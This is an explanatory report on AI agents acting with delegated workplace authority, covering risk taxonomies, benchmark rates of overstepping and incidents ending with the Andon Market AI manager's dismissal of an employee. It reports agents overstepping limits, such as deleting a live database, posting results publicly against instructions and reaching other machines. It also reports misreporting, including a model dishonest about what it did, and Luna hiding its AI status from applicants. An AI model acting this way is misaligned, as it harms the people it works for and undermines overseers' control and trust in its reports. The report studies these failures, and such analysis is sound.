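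This scheme shows where a firm's power ends more clearly than the three levels do, but it concentrates on failures between agents, so it largely leaves out the recruiter who approves 380 rejections. The five warehouses are also hard to place, because their agents never exchange messages and each remains under singular governance. Reid and colleagues do warn, though, that many copies of one agent will repeat the same flaw.

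*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects risks from many published frameworks and sorts them in two ways. The causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 23 subdivisions. In the causal taxonomy, the team lead's rejection is unintentional and happens after deployment. The cause is harder to settle, because the agent made the mistake and the recruiter approved it.

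The case could also go under either of two domains, overreliance on AI or the delegation of essential decisions. The software company Salesforce warned that its AI could send emails a sales manager had not reviewed. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, classifies this warning under delegation, although a failure to review looks just as much like overreliance.

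La Malfa and colleagues tested how easily 26 workers could use the repository's domains. The workers chose one domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", in 52% of classifications. Slattery and colleagues had added a category for such technical failures after a first attempt at coding 100 risks, because these were the most common risks that didn't fit elsewhere. The workers preferred the 15 workplace categories in 54 comparisons and an older list of generative-AI risks in 30, with 46 ties. They found a fitting category for 127 of 130 risks with the workplace list and 125 with the older one, so the workplace list is only slightly easier to use.

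Risks could also be sorted by accountability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes such a scheme, with types ranging from diffusion of responsibility to wilful indifference. That scheme would separate a vendor that did not know about the misread job titles from one that knew and did nothing, a distinction the three levels do not make.

### Risks without a malfunction

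*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) is a review from human factors, the study of how people and technology work together. It covers journal articles on systems with human-level intelligence or above. Only 16 articles met its criteria, and half of those were philosophical discussions. It sorts the risks into six categories: loss of control by owners or managers, unsafe goals, unsafe development, poor ethics and values, inadequate management, and threats to human existence. Inadequate management could apply to any firm with a staffing agent. But only three of the articles specified what the system would be doing, so the review is of little use on personnel work.

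Later studies by the same group imagined particular systems in detail. *When tomorrow comes*, by Salmon, Baber and colleagues, examined a future uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by such an intelligence. The researchers map a system's functions and the tasks, people and messages that connect them, then break one part at a time to see what happens. In the warehouse example, this might mean removing the message that tells whoever writes the rota where the packer lives. The packer would then be dismissed even if nothing else went wrong.

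Salmon and colleagues identified five categories of risk, including poor performance, badly aligned goals and enfeeblement (people losing abilities they no longer use). In a related paper, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon and McLean report that the most critical risks arise when the system pursues its goals at the expense of other things the organisation values, or becomes too intelligent for people to manage, rather than when it performs poorly. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2024), which studied an imagined system that manages road transport, also found risks beyond the system's stated goals, such as mismanaged public relations.

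These studies describe machines that do not exist, so they do not show how likely the risks are. They do show that the standalone level covers more than malfunctions. The staffing agent that cut overtime did what the managing director asked, and it did save money.

### Several meanings of "systemic"

Weidinger and colleagues treat a systemic impact as an effect on the larger system an AI system belongs to, which may be a whole economy or a clinic. On this reading, the firm of 500 people is a system, and an agent that gradually changes how the firm's departments deal with each other has a systemic impact even before any outsider notices.

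In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" has a narrower legal meaning. The definition, reproduced in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), covers risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. These risks must be able to spread at scale and must significantly affect the EU market, through either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to matters such as health, safety and fundamental rights. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) follow the Act and describe systemic risks as large-scale threats to entire societies or economies. They found 13 categories of these risks in 86 academic papers.

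The Act has a separate label, "high-risk", for systems with sensitive uses, including employment. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) gives the example of a system that evaluates job candidates. The system is high-risk because of its use, while the underlying model may pose systemic risk because of its capabilities, even before anyone uses it for recruitment. Discrimination that endangers whole communities can also count as systemic, but the Act's definition covers only models with sufficiently advanced capabilities. If the five warehouses screen with an older, cheaper model that falls outside the definition, it can still shut the team lead out of every supervisor's job in the area, and the vendor could truthfully tell the managing director that it carries no systemic risk under the Act.

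*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the definition for depending on "the most advanced" models, which may make it outdated before regulators can enforce it. The paper proposes dropping the requirement of an effect on the EU market and keeping the harms to health, safety, rights and society.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "systemic risk" for risks that arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy, and separates these from misuse and malfunction. The categories can overlap: the misread job title would be a malfunction, and its repetition at many employers could also be a systemic risk. This sense is closest to the systemic level defined at the start.

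*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "systemic" differently, for harmful behaviour that emerges when AI systems interact, such as an echo chamber in which a group of agents splits into opposing factions. This could happen among a single firm's agents without affecting anyone outside it.

### Where the levels blur

The interaction level includes both single bad decisions and habits that take months to form. *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (2025), which concerns AI systems that help people think, puts risks from particular exchanges and risks from an individual's long use at separate levels. Its third level is for risks from use across society. At each level, it covers both whether the model performs properly and whether people use it properly. A clearer screen may help a recruiter who misses one mistake on his first day, but it will probably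 not help one who opened every file in January and none in June.

Whether a failure belongs to the standalone or interaction level depends partly on what the firm told the agent. If the recruiter had written "no junior staff" without explaining that warehouses use "team lead" for very different jobs, the rejection could have come from the agent's misreading or the recruiter's vague instruction. A more capable agent or a clearer instruction might have prevented it.

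Faults can also move between levels. Weidinger and colleagues describe feedback loops in which the opinions of the people who label training data become part of a system's capabilities. A staffing agent with memory could produce a similar loop within one firm. If it stores the rejections that the recruiter carelessly approved in March as examples of what the firm wants, the recruiter's errors become part of the agent's behaviour in April. A tester who examined only the agent in April would classify the fault as standalone, and would need the March records to trace it to the recruiter.

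## What goes wrong when an AI agent acts on delegated authority?

Tracing a bad decision to its source also means identifying the kind of failure. Suppose the staffing agent sends a dismissal letter to a packer called Tom. It may have confused him with another Tom, which is an error because the agent had the right task but did it badly. Or the managing director may have written "let Tom go on Friday", meaning that he could leave early, and the agent misunderstood. Or the agent may have dismissed Tom because a lower wage bill improves the figure the firm judges it by, although its instructions ruled out dismissals. It then pursued another aim, in the sense that its actions served the figure at the expense of the instruction. Tom gets the same letter in all three cases, but clearer wording would have prevented only the misunderstanding.

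### What the instruction leaves out

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to clear last year's applications out of the recruitment folder. A human colleague would know to keep the file of the applicant who is suing the firm. The agent has only the instruction and whatever else it reads, so it may delete the file if neither mentions the lawsuit.

*AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes a similar clean-up job from the paper *Overeager Coding Agents*. Anthropic's coding agent deleted every file it found, including the only copy of the credentials for a live system.

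An instruction can also leave unclear what kind of action it permits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, draws on real cases. In one, a user allowed an agent to consult a developer forum about a fault. The agent posted a reply there under the user's name and included sensitive code in it. Zhang and colleagues count any action outside the assigned scope as harmful to the delegation relationship, even if it causes no other damage.

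### Access wider than the scope of authority

Suppose a firm gives an AI agent full use of a recruiter's mailbox so that it can book interviews. An applicant writes back asking for £2,000 more in salary, and the agent agrees in the recruiter's name. The firm never authorised the agent to negotiate pay, but its access to the mailbox lets it send any email, including one that agrees to a salary.

Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that in September 2026, Meta's Muse agent accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer Robb's address for the pick-up. Robb had set a permission to "Always" and thought the agent would still ask him about offers. Meta replied that the agent had breached no privacy controls, and promised a clearer prompt. Both accounts can be true, because the software enforced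 the permission Robb had set, which was broader than he thought.

An agent also tends to keep its access after the reason for it has passed. If the firm gives the agent access to payroll in December to pay the Christmas bonuses, and nobody revokes it, the agent may use it in March to dock a packer's wages. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, has a category for authority that spreads from one purpose to others in this way. It suggests that permissions should expire, or that someone should reconsider them when the agent enters a new context.

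### Rules lost from memory

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a task exceeds this limit, the software running the agent may replace older text with a summary, and any instruction missing from the summary stops affecting the agent's output. Suppose a recruiter writes on Monday, "show me every rejection before it goes out". By Wednesday the agent has read 300 applications, and its summary lists names and scores but not her request, so the agent sends the rejections without showing them to her.

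Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, seems to have met this problem in February 2026. According to SmarterArticles, she told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but in her real inbox, which was much larger, the agent started deleting emails without waiting. It carried on after she told it to stop, and she had to run to her computer to halt it.

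When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and that it had broken the rule. This reply is weak evidence against the memory explanation, because her question had just put the rule back into the text the model was processing.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's own models were also worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them specifically to remember helped. The agent at Andon Market, the later shop, likewise forgot the staff handbook.

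### A target pursued past its purpose

If a firm judges its agent by how fast it fills vacancies, the agent may meet that target by hiring supervisors mainly because they replied first, even if they are poorly suited to the job.

OpenAI describes a more troubling case, in which it asked a model to solve a problem and the model tried to obtain other systems' successful solutions, which were private. A copied solution would have counted as a success without showing whether the model could solve the problem. The model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting round a security check. It wrote this while it was working, so it is hard to argue that it had overlooked the check, though it may have misjudged how much the user would mind.

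### Passing the task to other agents

The managing director asks the staffing agent to find savings in the warehouse without dismissing anyone. The staffing agent asks a finance agent for £60,000 of warehouse savings. The finance agent asks a scheduling agent to plan for two fewer people. That last request looks routine, and nothing in it shows that the managing director ruled out dismissals.

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, which predates their work on controls, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) examine such chains inside a single organisation. They expect departments to automate separately and then connect their agents, because a personnel agent that processes a new employee needs an IT agent to open accounts and a finance agent to set up pay. Two of the failures they identify would explain the lost limit: information disappears as messages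 pass between agents, and agents make wrong assumptions about what information other agents have. The staffing agent's request for £60,000 was safe only if the finance agent had also read the managing director's instruction.

Access can also grow along the chain of delegation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegation failures from the user's side, recorded 42 cases in which an agent exceeded its scope when it handed work to other agents, for example by giving them excessive permissions. These made up only 0.6% of its total, but that may be only because few of the agents had handed work on.

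### How often agents overstep

Nobody has counted how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary office work. Zhang and colleagues turned 44 real cases in which agents had gone wrong into 286 test tasks, each of which gave the agent a chance to overstep. SmarterArticles reports that agents built on four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model, the software around it and how much reasoning the researchers allowed. Because the tasks were based on past failures, the result does not mean that agents would overstep this often in ordinary work.

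In the test's matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague brief, and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions. A firm that guards its agent only against attackers would miss much of the problem. More reasoning did not reliably reduce overstepping. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less with it and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

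The test also found no correlation between how well an agent completed its tasks and how often it overstepped. This result comes from 24 combinations of only four models, so it can't establish much about capability in general, but it gives buyers a reason to ask about task performance and overstepping separately.

Agents can also ask for approval too often. *Babysitting AI Agents* counted 276 cases of agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, and 81 of agents asking when they should have proceeded. People may be more likely to report a deleted file than an unnecessary question, so the true ratio could be more even. In another 52 cases the agent stepped outside its role, for example by changing a document when the user wanted recommendations.

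### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose that replacing the warehouse supervisor takes 100 steps, from reading the resignation to setting up the new payslip, and that the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the result of one step doesn't change the odds of another, the chance that all 100 succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
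| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Real agents can do better than this because they can repair mistakes. If the agent finds and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the chance of finishing 100 steps with no uncorrected error rises from 37% to 90%. But whether an error can be repaired depends on the kind of step. The agent can correct a wrong date in a draft contract, but it cannot unsend a rejection that the applicant has already read.

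Errors can also be correlated, which changes the calculation. An agent might read the firm's job codes correctly in 99 tasks out of 100 and misread them at every step of the hundredth. Its average success per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of its tasks without a mistake, instead of the 37% expected if each task had 100 steps and errors were independent. If the failed task was screening applicants, the firm has made a hundred bad rejections in one afternoon, with no warning from the previous 99 tasks. METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others suggests that real errors cluster somewhat like this.

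Correlated errors do the most damage when one agent checks another's work. Suppose the firm has a second agent check every step. If it catches nine errors in ten, the chance of an error-free run is again 90%. If it runs on the same model, overlooks many of the same things and catches only half the errors, the chance is 61%. Reid and colleagues warn of this weakness in agents built on similar models, and add that agents may reinforce each other's errors when they are supposed to assess them independently. The second agent's agreement would then give the firm little extra assurance.

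Reliability may also fall as the task goes on, for instance because the agent loses earlier instructions from its memory. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each of the first 50 steps right, and a 98% chance for each of the next 50, has only a 22% chance of getting all 100 right.

### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit, which lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a freeze, when nothing on the live system was supposed to change. Lemkin found the loss himself, on the ninth day of his test according to Tom's Hardware.

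Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data, but the cause is much less certain. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had panicked after some queries came back empty. It also told him that he could not roll the database back. But Lemkin recovered the data, and The Stack points out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent's error about recovery is a reason to doubt its explanation for the deletion too.

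If Lemkin's account of his instructions is right, he had told the agent to leave the system alone. The agent may have lost the freeze instruction from its memory, or it may have treated the freeze as covering the program but not the data. The published evidence is not enough to tell whether the agent made an error or misunderstood, and it gives no particular reason to suspect that the agent had another aim. It does show that the agent had too much access. The changes Masad announced included automatically separating the development databases from the live ones.

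A later accident is easier to classify. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he returned to a message from the agent saying it had accidentally deleted his syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered them from a backup. Plain error is the most likely explanation, because renumbering pages gave the agent no reason to delete anything and it reported the loss before Baude had noticed it.

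### The model that posted in public

In an earlier report, published in July 2025, Reid and colleagues argued that most risks to organisations came from agents that were not capable enough, and few from deceptive ones. A year later, OpenAI described trouble with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Much of the trouble came from the model's persistence.

OpenAI had set the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had told the model to post results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, and had restricted its access to outside sites. When the model found a significant improvement, it instead followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to submit their results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub.

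OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by a model from Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. A firm can't undo this kind of disclosure the way it can restore a deleted database from a copy.

The model could plausibly have misunderstood, since its two sets of instructions conflicted and it did what one of them asked. An employee might also have wondered which applied, but would probably have taken the blocked access to GitHub as the answer. The model kept trying for about an hour, although earlier models had given up at the same point. It therefore put finishing the submission ahead of the restriction. The record isn't evidence of a hidden purpose, because the contest had openly asked for the result to be published.

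OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed these failures, but it noticed them because it had kept the model's use limited and monitored. It paused access, added safeguards and later restored limited use. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model found that a resource had disappeared, then connected to other machines belonging to the same user and tried but failed to reach colleagues' machines.

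### The model OpenAI held back

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) claimed that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why in an interview published in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. According to Jain, the model was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

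OpenAI's own researchers noticed this while testing the model, before its public release. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", her word for giving up when it runs into difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy and could finish harder tasks without help. The managing director can see when an agent gives up on filling a vacancy, but an agent that persists may look like an improvement until she finds out how it filled the post.

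The evidence is thinner than in the speedrun case. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* traces the account to the same interview with the Wall Street Journal, which describes no individual task and gives no failure rates. The published facts also don't support a word as strong as "deception". A model that reports an email as sent when it wasn't may have lost track of what it did, or may have produced the report most likely to satisfy the user. Outsiders would need to compare the instructions, the actions and the model's working notes to tell which happened. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how the episode looks, but it gave up a launch over these results, which it is unlikely to have done for a trivial fault.

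GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model's documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. But the model left out known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did, so a manager who relies on its reports would have trouble noticing when it had gone beyond its instructions.

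## What happened when a language model managed a shop and its staff?

An AI agent with authority over staff can also do harm by not using it. At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, the AI agent in charge let a worker arrive late for most of their shifts and recommended dismissal only after people reminded it of its own rules. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, ran the shop as an experiment. It announced the dismissal on 14 August 2026 and said it knew of no earlier one by an AI boss.

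### A lease, a card and an instruction

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and told an AI agent called Luna to open a shop and make a profit. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a company card and internet access. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. The shop opened on 1 April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games. Moneywise reports that customers tell Luna what they are buying over a corded phone, and Luna shows the total on an iPad.

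Andon Labs' staff helped set up and oversee the shop. NBC News reports that they opened Luna's bank and email accounts, still approved significant purchases and gave it a list of first priorities, which included hiring someone to run the shop from day to day. In its launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company instead says that the shop has human employees because Luna "knew that she needed them". Andon Labs also ran software that checked Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerted the company when Luna broke a rule.

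*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post written in the name of its AI agent, Luna, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consults "the Board" when stuck. The Next Web counters that every important decision followed a human prompt. Both accounts could be true, because most decisions in a shop are small.

Andon Labs owns Andon Market through a subsidiary, although the shop's website calls it "AI-owned". The company delegated management to Luna but kept an employer's duties. It is the legal employer of everyone who works at the shop, and they have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise, qualified with the words "For now", that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

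### Hiring after one call

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, a recruitment website, and interviewed about 20 people by voice with its camera off. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the calls lasted five to 15 minutes each. Luna offered some applicants a job after one call. It rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. Retail experience is a reasonable criterion for a shop assistant, but a ten-minute call leaves little time to check an applicant's claims.

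Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When one remarked that they couldn't see its face, it replied that it was an AI and had none. It had left this out of the job adverts because, in its words quoted by The Next Web, the fact would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". This implies that some applicants would care who their manager was. They would want to know before spending time on an application, but telling them would have made it harder for Luna to fill its posts.

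Success, a business magazine, reports that Luna set the women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired. This is weak evidence of discrimination because so few people were involved. Fortune reports two full-time employees, and another report says three people were hired before the dismissal. The store lead was a man, so a difference in role might also explain the gap.

### Running the shop

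Nobody was scheduled to work the day after the opening because Luna had lost track of the rota. It emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the spare 999 on the shop floor. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently after making a mistake with a website's location menu. People noticed these mistakes quickly, and most cost little.

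Luna also watched the staff. According to Success, it updated the employee handbook after camera footage showed an employee checking a phone during a quiet hour. A human manager might have ignored the phone or mentioned it to the employee rather than changing the rules for everyone. Luna was later much less reliable at applying the rules than at changing them. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists surveillance and false statements about the shop among the problems.

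The shop depended on Luna even for simple sales. In June, two clinicians from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee present could not take their money because nobody had authorised staff to accept payment. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Luna never answered some of their messages, and the mugs arrived broken.

Employees gave very different accounts of working there. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity" (*the first human fired by ai*, 2026). He worried more about the shop's failure to make money. Another worker told Time magazine that the arrangement sickened him and that he stayed because he needed a job, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the Time article.

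The shop has made sales but no profit. Its balance fell from about $100,000 in early March to $66,612 on 22 June, according to notes from the AI Engineer (2026) conference. After five months it was $61,186, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. These figures are hard to interpret without accounts. The last drop, $5,426 over several weeks, is less than one month's rent, so either sales covered most of the costs by then or Andon Labs paid some of them separately. The balance also excludes the value of unsold stock.

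### From handbook to dismissal

Luna wrote the handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, which quotes the agent's logs, describes the attendance policy. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook.

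One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If the first three fell within a month, Luna could have considered a written warning then. Instead it kept excusing the lateness. When the employee said they expected to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" because the shop was always quiet at that hour. The employee clocked in at 11:08. On a Sunday when they were working alone, they opened the shop 68 minutes late.

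TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's report, adds that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The same employee had also bought personal snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

When the employee messaged that they were going out in the middle of a shift, Luna told them to stop and come straight back, checked the door camera and reported to the Board that the shop was open and empty. The message called for an immediate response, whereas noticing a pattern of lateness requires looking back and counting, which Luna did only when people asked it to.

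Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and assess the employee against it. Luna found the policy and proposed a documented verbal warning. It argued against dismissal "given there's no prior formal step on file", but offered to go further if the staff thought it had given something too little weight.

The staff then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. According to TechFeed, these included a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole record, listed the lateness, the misuse of the card, the ignored instructions and the general unreliability, and recommended ending the person's employment. It also offered a milder alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.

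According to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*, Luna recommended dismissal only after the staff had asked it to think harder about whether the employee suited the job. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also mentions further prompting.

People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the employee the news in a conversation, so a person had to do it. Luna's authority over this decision was therefore somewhere between giving advice and making a decision that people had to approve.

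### Conflicting accounts

The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, and Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* also reports a formal warning before the dismissal. But Luna wrote in its own log that no formal step was on file. People at Andon Labs may have held the formal conversations, which would mean they were already managing the employee before they consulted Luna. Or Luna may have held them and lost the record. Either way, the formal conversations were missing from Luna's file, and they changed its recommendation more than any other fact.

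The handbook counted only unexcused late arrivals, so an employee to whom Luna had written "no problem at all" could reasonably argue that Luna had excused at least some of them. If people were giving formal warnings while Luna sent reassuring messages, the employee was also hearing opposite things from two authorities.

The Next Web identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs' announcement, which NDTV reproduces, lists Claude Opus 4.8, and the company is better placed to know. Andon Labs changed models over time, and by July Luna was running on Claude Fable 5. The newer model was no stricter. News Anyway reports that in July an employee who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged this as "no issue".

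### Seven models on the same facts

Andon Labs replayed the dismissal decision with seven AI models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four of them recommended dismissal every time and that more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it, and Andon Labs did not explain why. After a user of the social network X predicted that the older GPT-4o would keep the employee, Andon Labs tested that model too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

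With only three runs per model, a model that recommends dismissal half the time would still do so in all three runs one time in eight, and a model that recommends it a third of the time would never do so in about 30% of tests. The results therefore fit Andon Labs' claim that most models would have done the same, but they are only weak evidence of a trend with model capability.

The replay probably also began late in the sequence of events. If it included the staff's reminders, it tested what models recommend after a person has assembled the case, but not the harder task at the shop, which was noticing that there was a case.

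GPT-4o had a reputation for agreeing too readily with its users, and TechFeed notes that its reluctance to dismiss fits this pattern, though the test cannot prove a connection. A wish to please the employee would explain the reluctance, but the same reputation could equally have predicted more dismissals, since a model inclined to please the managers asking the questions would probably dismiss the employee. GPT-4o's low figure is therefore weak evidence against the idea that agreeableness towards Andon Labs' staff alone produced the dismissals.

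### The applicant nobody would vouch for

The models agreed more about hiring. While looking for a replacement, Luna considered an applicant whose record raised several concerns, including frequent job changes. Luna recommended hiring the applicant. The models did the same in all 21 replays, and they treated the job changes as a sign of broad experience.

Andon Labs then reminded the models of the dismissed employee's conduct, and in 18 of the 21 runs they switched to checking references before hiring. In the shop, Luna failed to reach any of the referees, gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring the applicant. Seventeen of the 21 replays ended the same way. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference check before hiring. None succeeded, so the applicant was not hired.

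A careful personnel manager would probably have required the reference from the start, whereas Luna went ahead with the hire once it had tried to get one. But all the runs concerned a single hiring case, and Andon Labs did not report giving it to human managers. Some of them might also have hired a shop assistant without a reference after a good trial shift.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also had Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, manage a café in Stockholm. Business Today (2026) reports that Mona went live on 18 April 2026 and had found the coffee beans, set menu prices, hired staff and applied for food permits. Its purchasing was poor. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.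 It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

Under Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café spent about $15,000 with suppliers and took in only $9,000. Andon Labs then switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the results improved modestly. According to the AI Engineer notes, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson cautioned that the models are hard to compare because conditions had also changed.

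Mona and Luna treated their staff similarly. TechFeed reports that the two agents approved all 26 requests for leave they received and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. This makes The Next Web's account that Luna gave warnings for months harder to believe. The two agents ran on models from different companies, so the leniency probably doesn't come from Claude alone. But Andon Labs built both set-ups, so its design could be part of the cause.

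Approving every request can also create legal trouble for an employer. Luna once approved a seven-day working week, which may have breached California's labour law. Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would have been responsible for any breach.

### Who dismissed the employee?

OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), another AI-generated entry in the incident database, records that the AI fired the employee, but leaves out the reminders and the people who reviewed the AI's recommendation and acted on it. InternetUA points out that algorithms had already dismissed workers, for example in delivery, so this case is a first only in that a language model made the decision.

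At the other extreme, LobsterBlog argues that Luna complied only after a manager had made clear that they wanted a dismissal. The order of events partly supports this, since Luna first proposed a warning and invited the staff to correct it. But the staff had also given it a relevant new fact. Under the handbook, repeated lateness became grounds for dismissal only after a warning, so a fair-minded human manager might have changed their mind too. Luna also kept a milder option open, which is hard to explain if it was only following a hint. Andon Labs would need to replay the case with the fact alone and with the question alone to separate their effects.

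Petersson's third conclusion is that Luna was more lenient than a human manager, who would have dismissed the employee much sooner. This is plausible given the logs, but it is his estimate rather than a measured comparison. The leniency did not clearly help the employee, since an early warning tells someone that their job is at risk while they can still change their habits. Workers also cannot count on future models to be as lenient. According to InternetUA, Petersson warned that developers increasingly train models to be more ruthless and to follow goals.

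The evidence suggests that people at Andon Labs noticed a problem that Luna had not acted on, supplied the facts missing from its file, and dismissed the employee on its recommendation.

### What one staged case can show

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as calling the dismissal a single event in which the company had to remind Luna to act. Andon Labs had not been sure that current models would make such a decision at all. One case shows that they can, but not how often they would do so in ordinary firms or whether they would choose the right people. This employee's record was also unusually clear. Someone who is late because of a sick child, or whose work is hard to measure, would be a much harder test of an agent's judgement.

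Andon Labs gains from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of Y Combinator, one of its backers, describes a plan to build organisations that run without people in the loop, and calls the safety such people provide a mirage. A first dismissal by an AI boss is good publicity for that plan. But Andon Labs' account of the sequence of events is more credible because the company also published the reminders, which weaken its own headline.

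The conditions were also unusual, because Andon Labs guaranteed the wages and its researchers had a professional interest in reading the agent's logs. A firm that used Luna to save money on managers might have nobody reading them, in which case the lateness would probably have continued.

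## How do language models choose among job applicants?

Andon Labs' replays of the reference check involved one applicant. Other researchers have run tens of thousands of applications through language models, mostly to test whether the models treat equally qualified people alike.

In the simplest arrangement, software puts a job description and a CV into a prompt and asks the model to assess the applicant. *FAIRE* (2025), a benchmark for bias in CV screening, uses two versions: the model either scores each CV on several criteria against the job description or ranks a batch of five CVs. A firm can also ask for a plain yes or no, with or without reasons. Some systems first convert every CV to the same layout and remove personal details, as *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) illustrates. Ranking compares each CV with the others in its batch, so an applicant's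 chances may depend partly on which other CVs the software groups with theirs.

### One CV, two names

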